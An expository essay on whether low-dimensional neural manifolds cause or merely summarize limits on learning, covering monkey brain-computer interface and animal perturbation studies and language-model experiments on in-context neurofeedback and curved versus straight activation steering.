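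Sadtler and colleagues presume that the manifold reflects the underlying circuitry, while Bayones and colleagues write that the geometry itself constrains which patterns an animal can learn immediately. These claims differ because a projection can reveal constraints that lie elsewhere.

### A cause, a summary or a marker

The boldest reading is that the manifold is itself a cause of what the monkey learns. A pattern in the activity of neurons could be a cause in the same way that temperature, a pattern in the motion of a gas's molecules, is a cause of pressure. We can call temperature a cause because, in a sealed container, a given rise in temperature raises the pressure by the same amount however we heat the gas. By that standard, the manifold is a cause if changing it changes which decoders are easy to learn, and does so in the same way whether new connections, new inputs or a new task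 produced the change.

A more modest reading is that the manifold summarizes a real limit on what the network can do, much as a posted weight limit summarizes what a bridge can bear. The sign doesn't hold up the bridge, and an engineer could replace it with a long description of the girders and bolts, but a lorry that exceeds the limit is still in danger.

The manifold could also be a marker of something else that limits learning, such as the wiring, the inputs or the task. It would then predict what a monkey can learn without causing the limit, as a barometer predicts storms without causing them. Those predictions could fail if circumstances changed. For example, if the limit lies in the inputs, a monkey that gained new ones might master an outside-manifold decoder even though its manifold that morning looked the same as before.

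A Sherringtonian, who explains cognition by specific neurons and their connections, can accept that the manifold is a summary or a marker. The Hopfieldian view, which explains cognition by population spaces, would have a clear advantage only if the manifold itself were causal.

### What the experimenters changed in 2014

The philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account of causation offers a way to choose between these readings. On this account, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) summarizes it, causal relationships concern what would change if someone intervened on part of a system. For example, air pressure causes a barometer's needle to move because changing the pressure moves the needle, while moving the needle leaves the pressure unchanged. The intervention must also not affect the outcome except through the part it changes.

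Sadtler and colleagues intervened on the decoder and measured the manifold each morning without altering it. They showed that the choice of decoder affected how much the monkeys learned, but they did not test whether a monkey with a different manifold would have learned different decoders.

Jazayeri and Afraz (2017) argue in *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code* that an experiment supports a causal conclusion only about a variable that the experimenter sets independently of everything else. Suppose an experimenter plays sounds from random positions, records from an animal's auditory pathway and watches how the animal responds. The sounds cause both the neural activity and the behaviour, but the link between the activity and the behaviour is only a correlation, because the experimenter set neither of them. The link between the manifold and learning in the 2014 experiment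 is also only a correlation.

A defender of the causal claim can answer that learning depends on where the decoder lies relative to the manifold, and that experimenters can change this relative position by moving either one. They can therefore study the manifold's effect without changing the manifold, just as someone can learn about a lock by trying different keys. This is a good answer to the objection that the manifold merely predicted the outcome without causing it. Sadtler and colleagues chose the decoders themselves and matched the within-manifold and outside-manifold decoders on how much they disrupted control at first, so a chance correlation between the manifold and something like the monkey's mood that day is unlikely to explain the difference in learning.

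But the intervention did not isolate the manifold's effect. Tilting a decoder away from the manifold probably also tilted it away from the directions that inputs can easily push and from the patterns that the monkey's usual commands produce. Any of these changes could have made the decoder hard to learn. When Gurnani separated controllability from variance in simulations, learning followed controllability, as we would expect if the manifold is a marker rather than a cause.

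A direct test would change the manifold and keep the decoder the same. The multi-day experiments come closest, because the monkeys' activity moved into new dimensions. But producing that new activity was the learning, so it can't also be an independent cause of the learning. To meet the standard that temperature meets, experimenters would have to change the manifold in several different ways and find that the same decoders became easy to learn each time.

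### Is the manifold a by-product of a simple task?

Low-dimensional activity may reflect the experiment more than the brain. Humphries (2020), in *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction*, distinguishes a weak principle, that reducing the dimensions of neural data is a convenient tool, from a strong one, that the circuit actually computes with those few dimensions. He warns that a simple task may use only a few of the dimensions that a population can reach. The monkeys in the 2014 experiment moved a cursor to eight targets on a flat screen, a task that required little complex neural activity.

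Sadtler and colleagues accept that a richer task might have revealed more patterns, but argue that their manifold already captured some of the key constraints. The monkeys' failure to produce the missing patterns, even when doing so would have earned them juice, supports this claim. Humphries counts the result as "some evidence" for the strong principle.

The reply is weaker against a subtler version of the objection. In the re-aiming model, activity stays near the manifold because the monkey first varies the commands it used during calibration. The calibration task would then cause both the manifold and the difficulty of learning outside-manifold mappings, just as a drop in air pressure causes both a low barometer reading and a storm. A richer calibration task would change both, so in this model the manifold is a marker of the difficulty rather than its cause.

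Humphries also doubts that a few tens of neurons are enough to show how many dimensions a whole area's activity has. A monkey's primary motor cortex contains about 50 million neurons, so even a hundredfold reduction would leave 500,000 dimensions. He proposes adding neurons to an analysis and counting the dimensions needed to capture a fixed share of their activity. If the count levels off, the result is consistent with the strong principle, and if it keeps growing, that is evidence against it. The answer would matter a great deal for claims about how motor cortex computes, but less for the 2014 result, which concerns the joint activity of the ninety units that the monkeys had to control.

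### A manifold that depends on the method

The estimated manifold also depends on analysis choices unrelated to the animal. Using a recording of 95 neurons from the sea slug *Aplysia*, Humphries shows that the estimated number of dimensions falls as the time bins get longer. Two neurons may rarely fire within the same few milliseconds even though their firing rates rise and fall together over seconds, so longer bins reveal more shared activity.

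He gives another example from about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice, where 128 dimensions accounted for about 86 percent of the variance. The count of 128 may be too low because each measurement covered half a second, or too high because the method was linear and linear methods overcount the dimensions of a curved surface. The same recording can therefore support either principle. Westheimer (2026), in *Neural and perceptual manifolds regarded geometrically*, says more generally that manifold analysis depends critically on the data and on how well the tools suit them.

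Sadtler and colleagues agree that their estimate of ten dimensions means little outside the context of their choices. They argue that a poor estimate would only have narrowed the gap between the two kinds of decoder. That defends the comparison, but it doesn't make the manifold a good candidate for a cause, because the estimated manifold depends on the bin width an analyst picks and what a monkey can learn does not. This dependence is acceptable if the manifold is only a summary, since a coarse summary and a detailed one can both be accurate.

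Bayones and colleagues call a low-dimensional structure a subspace until there is evidence that it recurs across sessions, that its shape survives different methods of analysis, and that a known mechanism produces the constraint. The 2014 experiment showed that a subspace predicts a constraint, but researchers still dispute the mechanism and have proposed rival models of learning. Bayones and colleagues therefore go further than their own criteria allow when they use the phrase "causal force".

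The dimensions that an analysis discards may matter too. In *Sleep reveals dynamics integrating and segregating movement and stimulus representations in V1*, researchers used activity during non-REM sleep to divide the neural space of primary visual cortex into subspaces, then tried to identify which natural scene an animal was seeing while awake. Each on-manifold dimension carried more information about the scene than an off-manifold one, but there were so many off-manifold dimensions that together they carried substantially more. This counts against treating the manifold as the only part of neural space that matters, at least in visual cortex. Humphries expects the strong principle to hold up better in systems that control movement, because movements are simpler than the visual world.

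### The case for pushing activity directly

If the difficulty is that nobody set the neural activity, experimenters could set it directly. Jazayeri and Afraz compare an experimenter who can do this to a Martian who studies a clock and can move every atom inside it. Moving atoms at random would break the clock without revealing much. The Martian would do better to turn a whole cogwheel, moving its atoms together and keeping their relative positions. For neurons, the equivalent is an on-manifold perturbation, which changes their activity in the combinations they normally produce. An off-manifold perturbation breaks those combinations.

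The inference depends on the kind of perturbation and on what the animal then does:

| Perturbation | Behaviour | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| On-manifold | Changes as the recordings predict | These neurons carry signals that control the behaviour, and a smaller group might be enough |
| On-manifold | Does not change | The earlier correlation was a side effect, or other neurons have to change as well |
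| Off-manifold | Changes selectively | These neurons matter, and the combinations that the perturbation broke do not |
| Off-manifold | Does not change | Very little, since the perturbation may simply have missed the relevant patterns |

Jazayeri and Afraz illustrate the last row with an experiment on the premotor cortex of mice. Silencing a large part of it on one side of the brain had no effect on the activity that distinguished the mouse's planned movements. Silencing both sides disrupted that activity strongly, even after accounting for the larger volume of tissue silenced. The two hemispheres normally work together, so one could make up for the other. After only the first test, an experimenter might have wrongly concluded that the area was unimportant.

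On-manifold perturbations are hard to produce. With ninety units and a ten-dimensional manifold, a push in a random direction has on average only a ninth of its squared length inside the manifold. In *Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception*, researchers stimulated about a cubic millimetre of inferior temporal cortex, which helps animals recognize objects, and made pictures that reproduced how the stimulation altered what the subject saw. A scoring algorithm rated only 3 of 20 pictures as natural images. From this, the researchers infer that stimulation usually forces neural activity off its natural manifold.

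Timing also complicates what counts as off-manifold. Jazayeri and Afraz would treat a perturbation as off-manifold if it produced a familiar pattern at the wrong moment. *Decodability, sensitivity, and criticality measured through single-neuron perturbations* instead proposes separate terms, "on-dynamics" and "off-dynamics", for whether a perturbation follows the usual course of activity. Long and Fee changed only the timing of activity by cooling a premotor region in songbirds, which slowed the sequence there. The birds sang more slowly but kept the overall form of the song. Because the cooling acted directly on the region, the result is more than a correlation: the speed of the sequence controlled the speed of the song.

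### How a push can reveal the source of the manifold

Perturbing neurons directly can also distinguish between explanations that recordings alone can't tell apart. Suppose two neurons always show equal activity, so their manifold is the line where r₁ = r₂. They might excite each other, or they might be unconnected and receive the same input. Recordings of their normal activity could look identical in both cases.

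Now an experimenter briefly drives neuron 1 alone, so the state jumps to (2, 0). If each neuron's activity fades at the same rate and nothing connects the two neurons, the state after one time constant is about (0.74, 0), which means neuron 2 has not responded.

If they excite each other with a strength of 0.9, the activity follows

dr₁/dt = −r₁ + 0.9r₂ and dr₂/dt = −r₂ + 0.9r₁

The push (2, 0) is the sum of (1, 1), which lies along the manifold, and (1, −1), which points away from it. The part along the manifold now fades at a rate of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and the other part at a rate of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. After one time constant, the state is about (1.05, 0.75), close to the manifold. The connections maintain the manifold here, whereas in the unconnected pair it reflects only the shared input.

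### A line of stable states in the mouse hypothalamus

*Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* (Vinograd, Nair and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this kind on a group of neurons in the hypothalamus of male mice that helps drive aggression. Earlier recordings had suggested that activity there follows a line attractor, a line of nearly stable states. Activity that moves along the line should stay close to where it lands, while activity that leaves the line should return to it. Position along the line seemed to track how aggressive the animal was.

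The equipment required the mice to keep their heads still, so they couldn't fight. Instead, the researchers had them watch another mouse attack an intruder, which engages many of the same neurons. They fitted a dynamical model to the activity and found a slow dimension along the line and a fast one perpendicular to it. After removing the other animals, they used light to activate either the five neurons that contributed most to the slow dimension or the five that contributed most to the fast one, in two-second pulses with 20 seconds between them.

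In eight mice, the researchers stimulated the slow-dimension neurons. Activity along the line rose further with each pulse, up to the third, and did not fall back to its starting level between pulses. In seven mice, they stimulated the fast-dimension neurons. Activity left the line during each pulse and then returned close to its earlier position. When the researchers first moved the activity along the line and then pushed it off, it returned to its new position instead of the original one. Stimulating randomly chosen neurons from outside both groups did not move the activity along the line or off it.

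The experimenters set the activity themselves, and the response depended on the direction in which they pushed it. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation that the line describes something real about the network. *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* reports a similar return to the nearest stable state in female mice. The researchers briefly inhibited the network while the mice moved freely, and a model fitted to the undisturbed activity predicted the path the activity took back to that state.

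Vinograd and colleagues also looked for what produces the line. They activated single slow-dimension neurons and measured the responses of others. In about 36 percent of pairs, one slow-dimension neuron affected another more strongly than any slow-dimension neuron affected a fast-dimension one. In mice where these effects were stronger, activity along the line also took longer to decay (r² = 0.87). The strength of these effects was unrelated to how quickly activity rose when an intruder appeared (r² = 0.01), so the rise may depend on inputs from elsewhere.

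These results fit best with the manifold as a summary of a real limit, and they suggest that local connections produce that limit. They don't show that the line is itself a cause, because the researchers moved the activity along the line and off it but did not change the line. The evidence about the line's source is also a correlation across only eight mice. A Sherringtonian could add that the two directions involved different cells, and that cells with strong mutual connections would be expected to keep one another active.

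The experiment also doesn't establish a link to behaviour, because neither kind of stimulation visibly changed what the mice did. The mice didn't have to learn anything either. The experiment shows that a network can pull its activity back towards a manifold, which would make outside-manifold patterns hard to sustain, but it doesn't show that this is what stopped the monkeys from learning to produce such patterns in 2014.

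### From population activity to behaviour

An experiment on leeches connects population activity to an action. As Humphries recounts, Briggman and colleagues stimulated part of a leech's nervous system, which then produced the motor pattern for either swimming or crawling. Some neurons' activity differed strongly between the two patterns, but raising or lowering it did not affect which pattern followed. The researchers then looked for the neuron that contributed most to separating the patterns in the low-dimensional space. Suppressing that neuron biased the system towards swimming, and exciting it biased the system towards crawling.

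The population analysis therefore identified a cause that the responses of individual neurons had not revealed. But the researchers manipulated one neuron, so the result supports the space as a guide to causes more than as a cause itself. Humphries adds that stimulation can alter activity in other regions, so a change in behaviour does not necessarily show that the brain uses the low-dimensional signal.

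O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence from motor cortex in *Direct neural perturbations reveal a dynamical mechanism for robust computation*. They perturbed activity in monkeys and, according to a seminar summary from the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, concluded that a self-contained low-dimensional system shapes motor cortical activity during reaching. Stimulation disturbed the monkeys' behaviour only to the extent that it changed activity within that system's subspace. The theory in *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) similarly predicts that perturbations that affect behaviour should be confined to a few dimensions, even if the recorded activity has many more.

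This is the best support so far for treating a population space as a cause. If two patterns of stimulation affect different neurons but have the same effect within the subspace, they should disturb the movement equally, just as two ways of heating a gas to the same temperature produce the same pressure. The finding concerns how activity within the subspace affects reaching. Stimulating the cortex during a reach doesn't show whether the subspace also determines which new decoders a monkey can learn.

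## Can a language model shift its own activations in a chosen direction?

Researchers have adapted the BCI task for language models, where they can record every unit instead of a sample of ninety. They choose a direction in a model's activation space, show the model scores or labels that depend on its activations along that direction, and instruct it to shift those activations one way or the other. Some models succeed when they can choose their own words. When the researchers fix the words, feedback alone produces small shifts at best, but an instruction that names a concept can produce large ones.

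A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. For each token, every layer of the model computes an activation, a vector that often has thousands of numbers (2,880 in GPT-OSS-20B). Each layer uses the activations of earlier tokens, so a score near the start of a conversation can change how the model processes a sentence near the end. The model's weights, the counterpart of the connections between neurons, stay the same throughout the conversation.

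### Labelled examples as feedback

In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) borrowed their method from neurofeedback, in which people see a live measure of their brain activity and try to change it. The researchers used 1,200 short first-person descriptions of morally acceptable or unacceptable behaviour, half to find activation directions and half for the experiments.

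To label a sentence, they averaged the activations over its tokens at one layer and measured how far the average lay along the chosen direction:

a = w · h

Here a is the dot product of the average activation h and the direction w. A sentence's label is 1 if its a is above the median for the sentences and 0 otherwise. For example, with only two units, w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), a is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. If the median is 1.5, the label is 1. The prompt contained up to 256 labeled sentences and described the label as a score of the activation of the model's "brain", but did not specify which direction the labels came from.

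Seven of the eight directions were principal components, ranked 1, 2, 4, 8, 32, 128 and 512 by variance. Li and colleagues fitted the eighth to separate acceptable from unacceptable behaviour, so it had a clear meaning. Most of the principal components overlapped with it little or not at all. The researchers tested four Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights and three smaller Qwen 2.5 models.

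In the reporting task, the model had to predict the label of a new sentence, and its score was the share it got right. In the control tasks, the prompt told the model to imitate label 0 or label 1. The model wrote its own sentence in the "explicit" version, while in the "implicit" version the researchers supplied one at random and measured the model's activations as it processed that sentence. They scored control by

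d = (a₁ − a₀) / s

where a₁ and a₀ are the average positions along the direction when the model imitates each label, and s is the typical spread within each condition. They ran each setting 100 times. They also swapped the labels between groups of sentences, so that a general response to the digit 1 could not pass for control.

### Variance and meaning both matter

The models reported labels more accurately as the number of examples grew. They did best with the moral direction and better with early principal components than with late ones. A simple classifier with direct access to the activations did much better, so the activations contained information that the models did not use in their answers.

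Control followed a similar order. The models controlled the moral direction best, and they controlled early principal components, such as the second, better than late ones, such as the 512th. Variance can't fully explain this order, because the models controlled the moral direction better than the first principal component, which captures the most variance.

Li and colleagues also measured how selective the control was, using "control precision", the size of the effect on the target direction divided by the average size of the effect across the principal components. A value above 1 means the target shifted more than the average component. Precision was above 1 for components 1 to 32 and below 1 for components 128 and 512, both when the model wrote the sentence and when it did not. They conclude that the controllable part of the space has between 32 and 128 dimensions, far fewer than the full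 space has.

That range is only a rough estimate, because the researchers tested no component between the 32nd and the 128th. The late components are less reliable than the early ones. Six hundred sentences can yield at most 599 principal components, so the 512th probably depends heavily on which sentences they used. A precision above 1 is also a weak standard. Prompts that targeted other directions usually moved activations along an early component better than prompts that targeted that component. If a monkey showed the same pattern, an experimenter would hesitate to say that it had learned the decoder.

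### Choosing words or controlling activations

A model that writes its own sentence can succeed without any special access to its activations. If the sentences labelled 1 all describe kindness, it can write another kind sentence, and the words will produce the right activations. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *In-Context Neurofeedback* and add that it also applies when the researchers supply the sentence. The model may have prepared to write something kind, and traces of that plan may remain in its activations as it processes the supplied sentence. Such traces would be a real shift that the sentence alone did not cause, but they wouldn't show that the model had found the direction other than by reading the examples.

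In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) tested the objection by having one model write sentences and scoring them from another model's activations. The writing model received a new score after each sentence, for 20 turns. They used 42 measures of activation, most chosen to be hard to guess from the text. Many were directions among low-ranked principal components, down to about the 3,000th. On their scale, 100 points span the 1st to the 99th percentile of ordinary sentences.

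Gemma-4-31B moved its own scores by 24 points in the instructed direction and Qwen3.5-27B moved its own by 11, while the other three models stayed within one point of zero. But Gemma and Qwen moved the other models' scores by similar amounts, and neither had a significant advantage on its own activations. They therefore seem to have succeeded at least partly by learning which sentences score well, even for directions with no obvious meaning.

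To remove that option, both groups also made the model repeat one fixed sentence. Aoki and colleagues ran 50 turns with each sentence on four models and showed the model a score from 0 to 100 after every repetition. In some sessions the score rewarded activations typical of a category such as positive sentences, and in others it rewarded the opposite. The two kinds of session differed significantly in the rewarded direction in 45 of 120 tests, and every effect was below half a standard deviation.

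Half of those tests concerned the model's answers about the sentence rather than its activations. Of the 60 tests on activations, 24 were significant. In at least 11 of the others, the one-sided P value was above 0.99, so the activations clearly moved the wrong way. That should not happen so often if the model was controlling its activations. Many of the differences, in both directions, may come from some other response to seeing high or low numbers.

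Baldelli and colleagues corrected for such responses by comparing each session with others that showed random scores, then comparing instructions to raise the score with instructions to lower it. After 30 turns, the gap between the two instructions was 1.8 points in Qwen3.5-27B, 1.1 in Qwen3.6-27B and 0.4 in Gemma-4-31B. It was within 0.2 points of zero in the other seven models. The effect is real but tiny. If scores for ordinary sentences follow a bell curve, 1.8 points is less than a tenth of a standard deviation. In the two Qwen models, the effect appeared within a few turns and then persisted, so a longer session might not have enlarged it much.

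### When the prompt names the direction

Models do far better when they don't have to discover the direction from scores. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked Anthropic's Claude models to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word. Their activations moved towards the pattern for that word, whether the prompt gave an instruction or offered an incentive.

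In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) repeated the task on 25 other models. Each model copied 50 neutral sentences, with and without an instruction to think about one of ten concepts, such as bread. The researchers found the direction for bread by recording the activation at the end of the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average activation for 99 unrelated words. They measured the instruction's effect as the change in the activation's position along the concept's direction, divided by the spread across sentences copied without the instruction.

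At the best layer, this effect was 14.0 in Llama 3.1 8B and 16.1 in GLM 4.6V, but only 1.4 in Gemma 4 31B. Most models could also control its size. When the prompt asked for an intensity of 1, 2, 3 or 4 out of 4, the activations usually moved further for higher numbers, and in Llama 3.1 8B the sizes of the shifts were almost always in the right order.

Other kinds of control were weak or absent. An instruction not to think about bread mostly left activations near their level when the prompt didn't mention bread, and the largest reduction below that level was 1.45. No model could confine the change to a layer specified in the prompt. Size and recency did not help. The small Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, had the best overall score, and some of the newest models were near the bottom.

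A commenter, agastya, objects that activation along the bread direction may partly encode that bread is relevant to the instruction. The model would then be representing its task rather than controlling its activations. The "do not think about" condition only partly answers this objection. It also names bread and has little effect, but bread is relevant to the two instructions in different ways. The objection matters less for the comparison with the monkeys, because in re-aiming, motor cortex activity also changes because a different command arrives.

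### Step by step against the monkeys' task

The scoring experiments with a fixed sentence are closest to the 2014 experiment, although they still differ from it at nearly every step.

| | Monkeys with a new decoder | Li and colleagues | Fixed sentence, Aoki and colleagues and Baldelli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Cursor movement, updated every 45 milliseconds | Labels on up to 256 earlier sentences, none on the model's own attempt | One score after each repetition |
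| Reward | Juice | None, only an instruction | None, only an instruction |
| Practice | 400 or 600 trials | One attempt | 50 or 30 turns |
| What can change | Inputs to motor cortex, its connections, or both | The text in the prompt | The scores in the prompt |

A monkey can correct the cursor in the middle of a movement, and its neural activity varies from trial to trial even when it aims at the same target. That variation lets it discover what works. When a language model repeats a fixed sentence, its activations can vary only if the preceding conversation changes, so the model has much less to learn from.

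The models' weights did not change, and Li and colleagues suggest that this explains why the models controlled only some directions while animals can learn to control single neurons. They say this learning typically takes animals hours or days, and they propose testing animals with drugs that block lasting changes in synapses. But Fetz and Baker's monkeys often needed only minutes, and re-aiming requires no new connections. If re-aiming explains the monkeys' fast learning, a language model with fixed weights and a changing prompt is a fair counterpart to a monkey in a single session, though not to one that practises for two weeks.

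### Is low variance hard for the same reason?

Li and colleagues consider their result consistent with the finding that monkeys learn decoders inside the intrinsic manifold more easily. The results look similar, but at least one cause of the monkeys' difficulty can't explain the models'. Low variance along a decoder slows a monkey's cursor because the cursor responds to the absolute size of the activity. Low variance alone would not have lowered the models' scores, because Li and colleagues divide the shift along a direction by the standard deviation along it. A shift of 5 along a direction with a standard deviation of 10 scores 0.5, and so does a shift of 0.05 along a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1.

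Feulner and Clopath's explanation, that an animal can't estimate the effect of activity it hardly ever produces, comes closer, since the models also had to work out a direction from limited evidence. But the threshold was the median, so about half the sentences got each label however little the activations varied. Late components were more likely hard because their labels followed no pattern the model could pick up from the text. That would also explain why the moral direction was the easiest.

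Controllability is the explanation most likely to apply to both. One instruction shifted activations along the bread direction much further than they varied across Kowalski and colleagues' neutral sentences. The new activations were far outside the usual range an experimenter would have estimated from those sentences alone, yet the model reached them at once. The concept resembles a command variable in the re-aiming model that is unused during calibration.

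None of these experiments separates variance from controllability, because the directions that models moved easily also had names or clear meanings. Researchers could pick two directions with equal variance across ordinary sentences, one that a known instruction shifts and one that no instruction they have tried shifts. They would then keep the sentence fixed and give the model only scores as feedback. If low variance is the obstacle, the two directions should be equally hard to shift. If the model can shift neither, it may be unable to find a direction from scores, which researchers could check by giving it the instruction known to shift the first direction.

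## Steering language models along and away from their usual activations

Researchers can change a language model's activations directly while it runs, rather than asking the model to shift them itself. Monkeys quickly learned decoders that read activity inside the intrinsic manifold and struggled with the others, so perhaps a language model will also respond better to steering along directions it already uses. Several experiments from 2026 support a version of this idea, mainly for large changes. But the support comes from experiments on language models rather than from the monkey results, because steering a model is a different problem from the one the monkeys faced.

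### How additive steering works

The most common method adds a vector to an activation. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, write it as

h ← h + αv

where h is the activation at one layer and token, v is the steering vector, and α sets the strength. The model's weights stay the same. The later layers continue from the altered activation as if the earlier layers had produced it.

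Researchers usually compute v as a difference of means. They collect prompts for which the model shows some behaviour, such as refusing a request, and prompts for which it does not. They average the activations in each group and subtract the second average from the first. If the averages are (4, 1) with the behaviour and (1, 1) without it, v is (3, 0). Steering with α = 1 moves (1, 1) to (4, 1), while α = 3 moves it to (10, 1), which overshoots (4, 1) by twice the distance between the averages. Alternatively, researchers train a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart and use the direction perpendicular to its boundary.

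### The span of a model's activations and the states it reaches

"A direction the model already uses" can mean a direction within the span of the model's activations, the smallest flat space that contains them all. This span roughly corresponds to the flat subspace in the monkey experiments. The phrase can also mean a path through states the model actually reaches, which corresponds to the bounded repertoire that limited the monkeys even inside their manifold.

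A difference-of-means vector is a weighted sum of activations that the model has produced, so it always lies within their span, though not necessarily along the few dimensions with the most variance. Being in the span therefore can't distinguish good steering from bad, and a large enough step within the span can still move the activations outside the range the model normally reaches.

Suppose a model represents the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1. The straight line from Monday to Thursday lies in the plane of the circle, so it stays within the span of these points. But the line's midpoint is 0.22 from the centre and between 0.8 and 1.2 from each of the seven days, so it represents none of them clearly. The shorter path around the circle would instead pass through Tuesday and Wednesday.

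The size of a step matters as well as its direction. A straight line from Monday to Tuesday stays within 0.1 of the circle, while one from Monday to Thursday gets as far as 0.78 from it.

### Following the curve through the days of the week

Language models arrange weekdays in a loop. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering around the loop works better than steering across it. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and similar questions about months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages.

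They averaged the activations at layer 28 over all questions with the same answer and reduced the averages to 64 principal components. They then fitted a smooth curve through the averages, following the known order of the answers. The curve was a closed loop for weekdays and months and had two ends for letters and ages.

They fitted a second curve to the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers. When the answer was Friday, the model put most of the probability on Friday and the rest mainly on nearby days, so the outputs formed a loop too. Before fitting the curve, they took the square root of each probability, which makes straight-line distance a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

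The two curves had similar shapes. Distances along the activation curve correlated strongly with distances along the output curve, while straight-line distances between the same activations correlated less well. Some of this correlation is expected, because distances along any two curves will correlate if the curves pass through the same items in the same order at fairly even spacing. The correlation mainly confirms that activations and outputs follow the same order.

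Intervening on the activations gave stronger evidence. For pairs such as Tuesday and Friday, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points along a path between the two averages and recorded the outputs over 16 prompts. The straight path was

(1 − t)h₀ + th₁

where t runs from 0 to 1. This is the same as additive steering from h₀ with v = h₁ − h₀ and α = t. The curved path followed the fitted curve between the same endpoints.

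On the curved path, the probability moved smoothly from one day to the next. On the straight path, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle an unrelated word was sometimes more likely than any of the days. To put a number on this, Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far each output p lay from the nearest point q on the output curve:

distance = −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

If p and q match, the sum is 1 and the distance is 0. If p puts all its probability on Monday while q is split evenly between Monday and Tuesday, the sum is 0.71 and the distance is 0.35. They added up these distances along the path and called the total its energy, so a low energy means the model's outputs stay close to natural ones.

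They also ran the test in reverse, choosing a path along the output curve and having a computer search for activations that would make the model produce it. The activations it found followed the activation curve more closely than a straight line did. The search could have found a very different route if the activation curve were only a description and had no effect on the output. The table scores the match by R², where 1 would be perfect.

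| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with distance along the output curve: measured along the activation curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Correlation with distance along the output curve: measured in a straight line | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Energy of the curved path | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Energy of the straight path | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
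| Reverse test: match between the recovered path and the activation curve (R²) | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Reverse test: match between a straight path and the activation curve (R²) | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The straight path's energy was about 2.8 times as high as the curved path's on average. But the curved path had a built-in advantage because it passes through the average activations for the days in between, and the output curve passes through the average outputs for those same days, so the outputs should look natural at least there. This objection applies less to the reverse test, because its target was a path of outputs. However, the reverse test compared the paths only in the directions along which the activation curve extends, so it ignored any deviation in other directions, and the match for ages was only moderate.

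Wurgaft and colleagues found the same contrast in two dimensions. They assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a five-by-five grid and gave the model the words visited on a long random walk across it. This was enough for the model's activations to take on the shape of the grid. Steering along the fitted surface moved the model's predictions up or down the grid without moving them sideways, while steering in a straight line made them jump.

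They also trained a small network to predict the next frame of a simple video in which a car climbs out of a valley. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill, while steering straight across produced blurred cars and then a jump. They calculated this network's "output" probabilities from distances between activations, so the match between the activation and output curves was partly built in, and the decoded pictures are more independent evidence.

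These results show that the route through activation space affects what the model does. Wurgaft and colleagues moved activations along the curve but did not change the curve itself, so their results fit the view that the manifold accurately summarizes how the network works at least as well as the view that it is a cause of the network's behavior. They also chose concepts that have a known order and whose values the model states in a single word. They did not test refusal or sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter its user), and they acknowledge that such traits may not have a simple geometry.

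### Steering a model's estimate of an average

Steering a model's activations off their usual path can change something the researcher meant to hold fixed. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave the small model Llama-3.2-1B whole numbers drawn at random from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the bell curve, so the model had in effect estimated the curve's mean and standard deviation.

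When Sarfati and colleagues kept the standard deviation at 100 and varied the mean from 300 to 700, the model's activations traced a curve. They then tried to steer activations for a mean of 300 to a mean of 500. Adding half the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300, which should work if the curve is straight, moved the predictions to a mean of 500 but spread them much too widely. Steering along a fitted curve shifted the mean and kept the spread close to 100.

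Classifiers gave a similar result. A steering vector made from the classifiers for means of 300 and 700 also distorted the spread. A path interpolated through a family of classifiers, one for each mean, kept the spread roughly constant between 300 and 500 but not beyond.

The model can produce wide predictions without steering. When the mean of the numbers in the list switched abruptly from 300 to 700, its predictions widened, and their spread took about 300 numbers to return to normal. Straight-line steering may have pushed the model into a similar state of uncertainty. The experiment shows that the activations left the curve for a standard deviation of 100, but not that they entered a state the model can't otherwise reach. Either way, the steering failed as a way to change only the mean.

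### When a straight line does as well

Curved steering has not always beaten straight steering, even on the weekday tasks. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) repeated the four tasks and compared a straight line, a curve fitted through the labelled averages, and a path from their own method. For that method, they trained an encoder, a small network that maps activations to points whose distances match the differences between the model's outputs. They then searched for the shortest path by that measure. The method needs a list of possible answers but not their order.

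| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy: straight line | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.026 | 0.188 |
| Energy: curve through labelled averages | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.023 | 0.208 |
| Energy: path from the trained encoder | 0.009 | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0.531 |
| Final probability of the target: straight line or labelled curve | 0.049 | 0.128 | 0.060 | 0.138 |
| Final probability of the target: path from the trained encoder | 0.202 | 0.467 | 0.074 | 0.785 |

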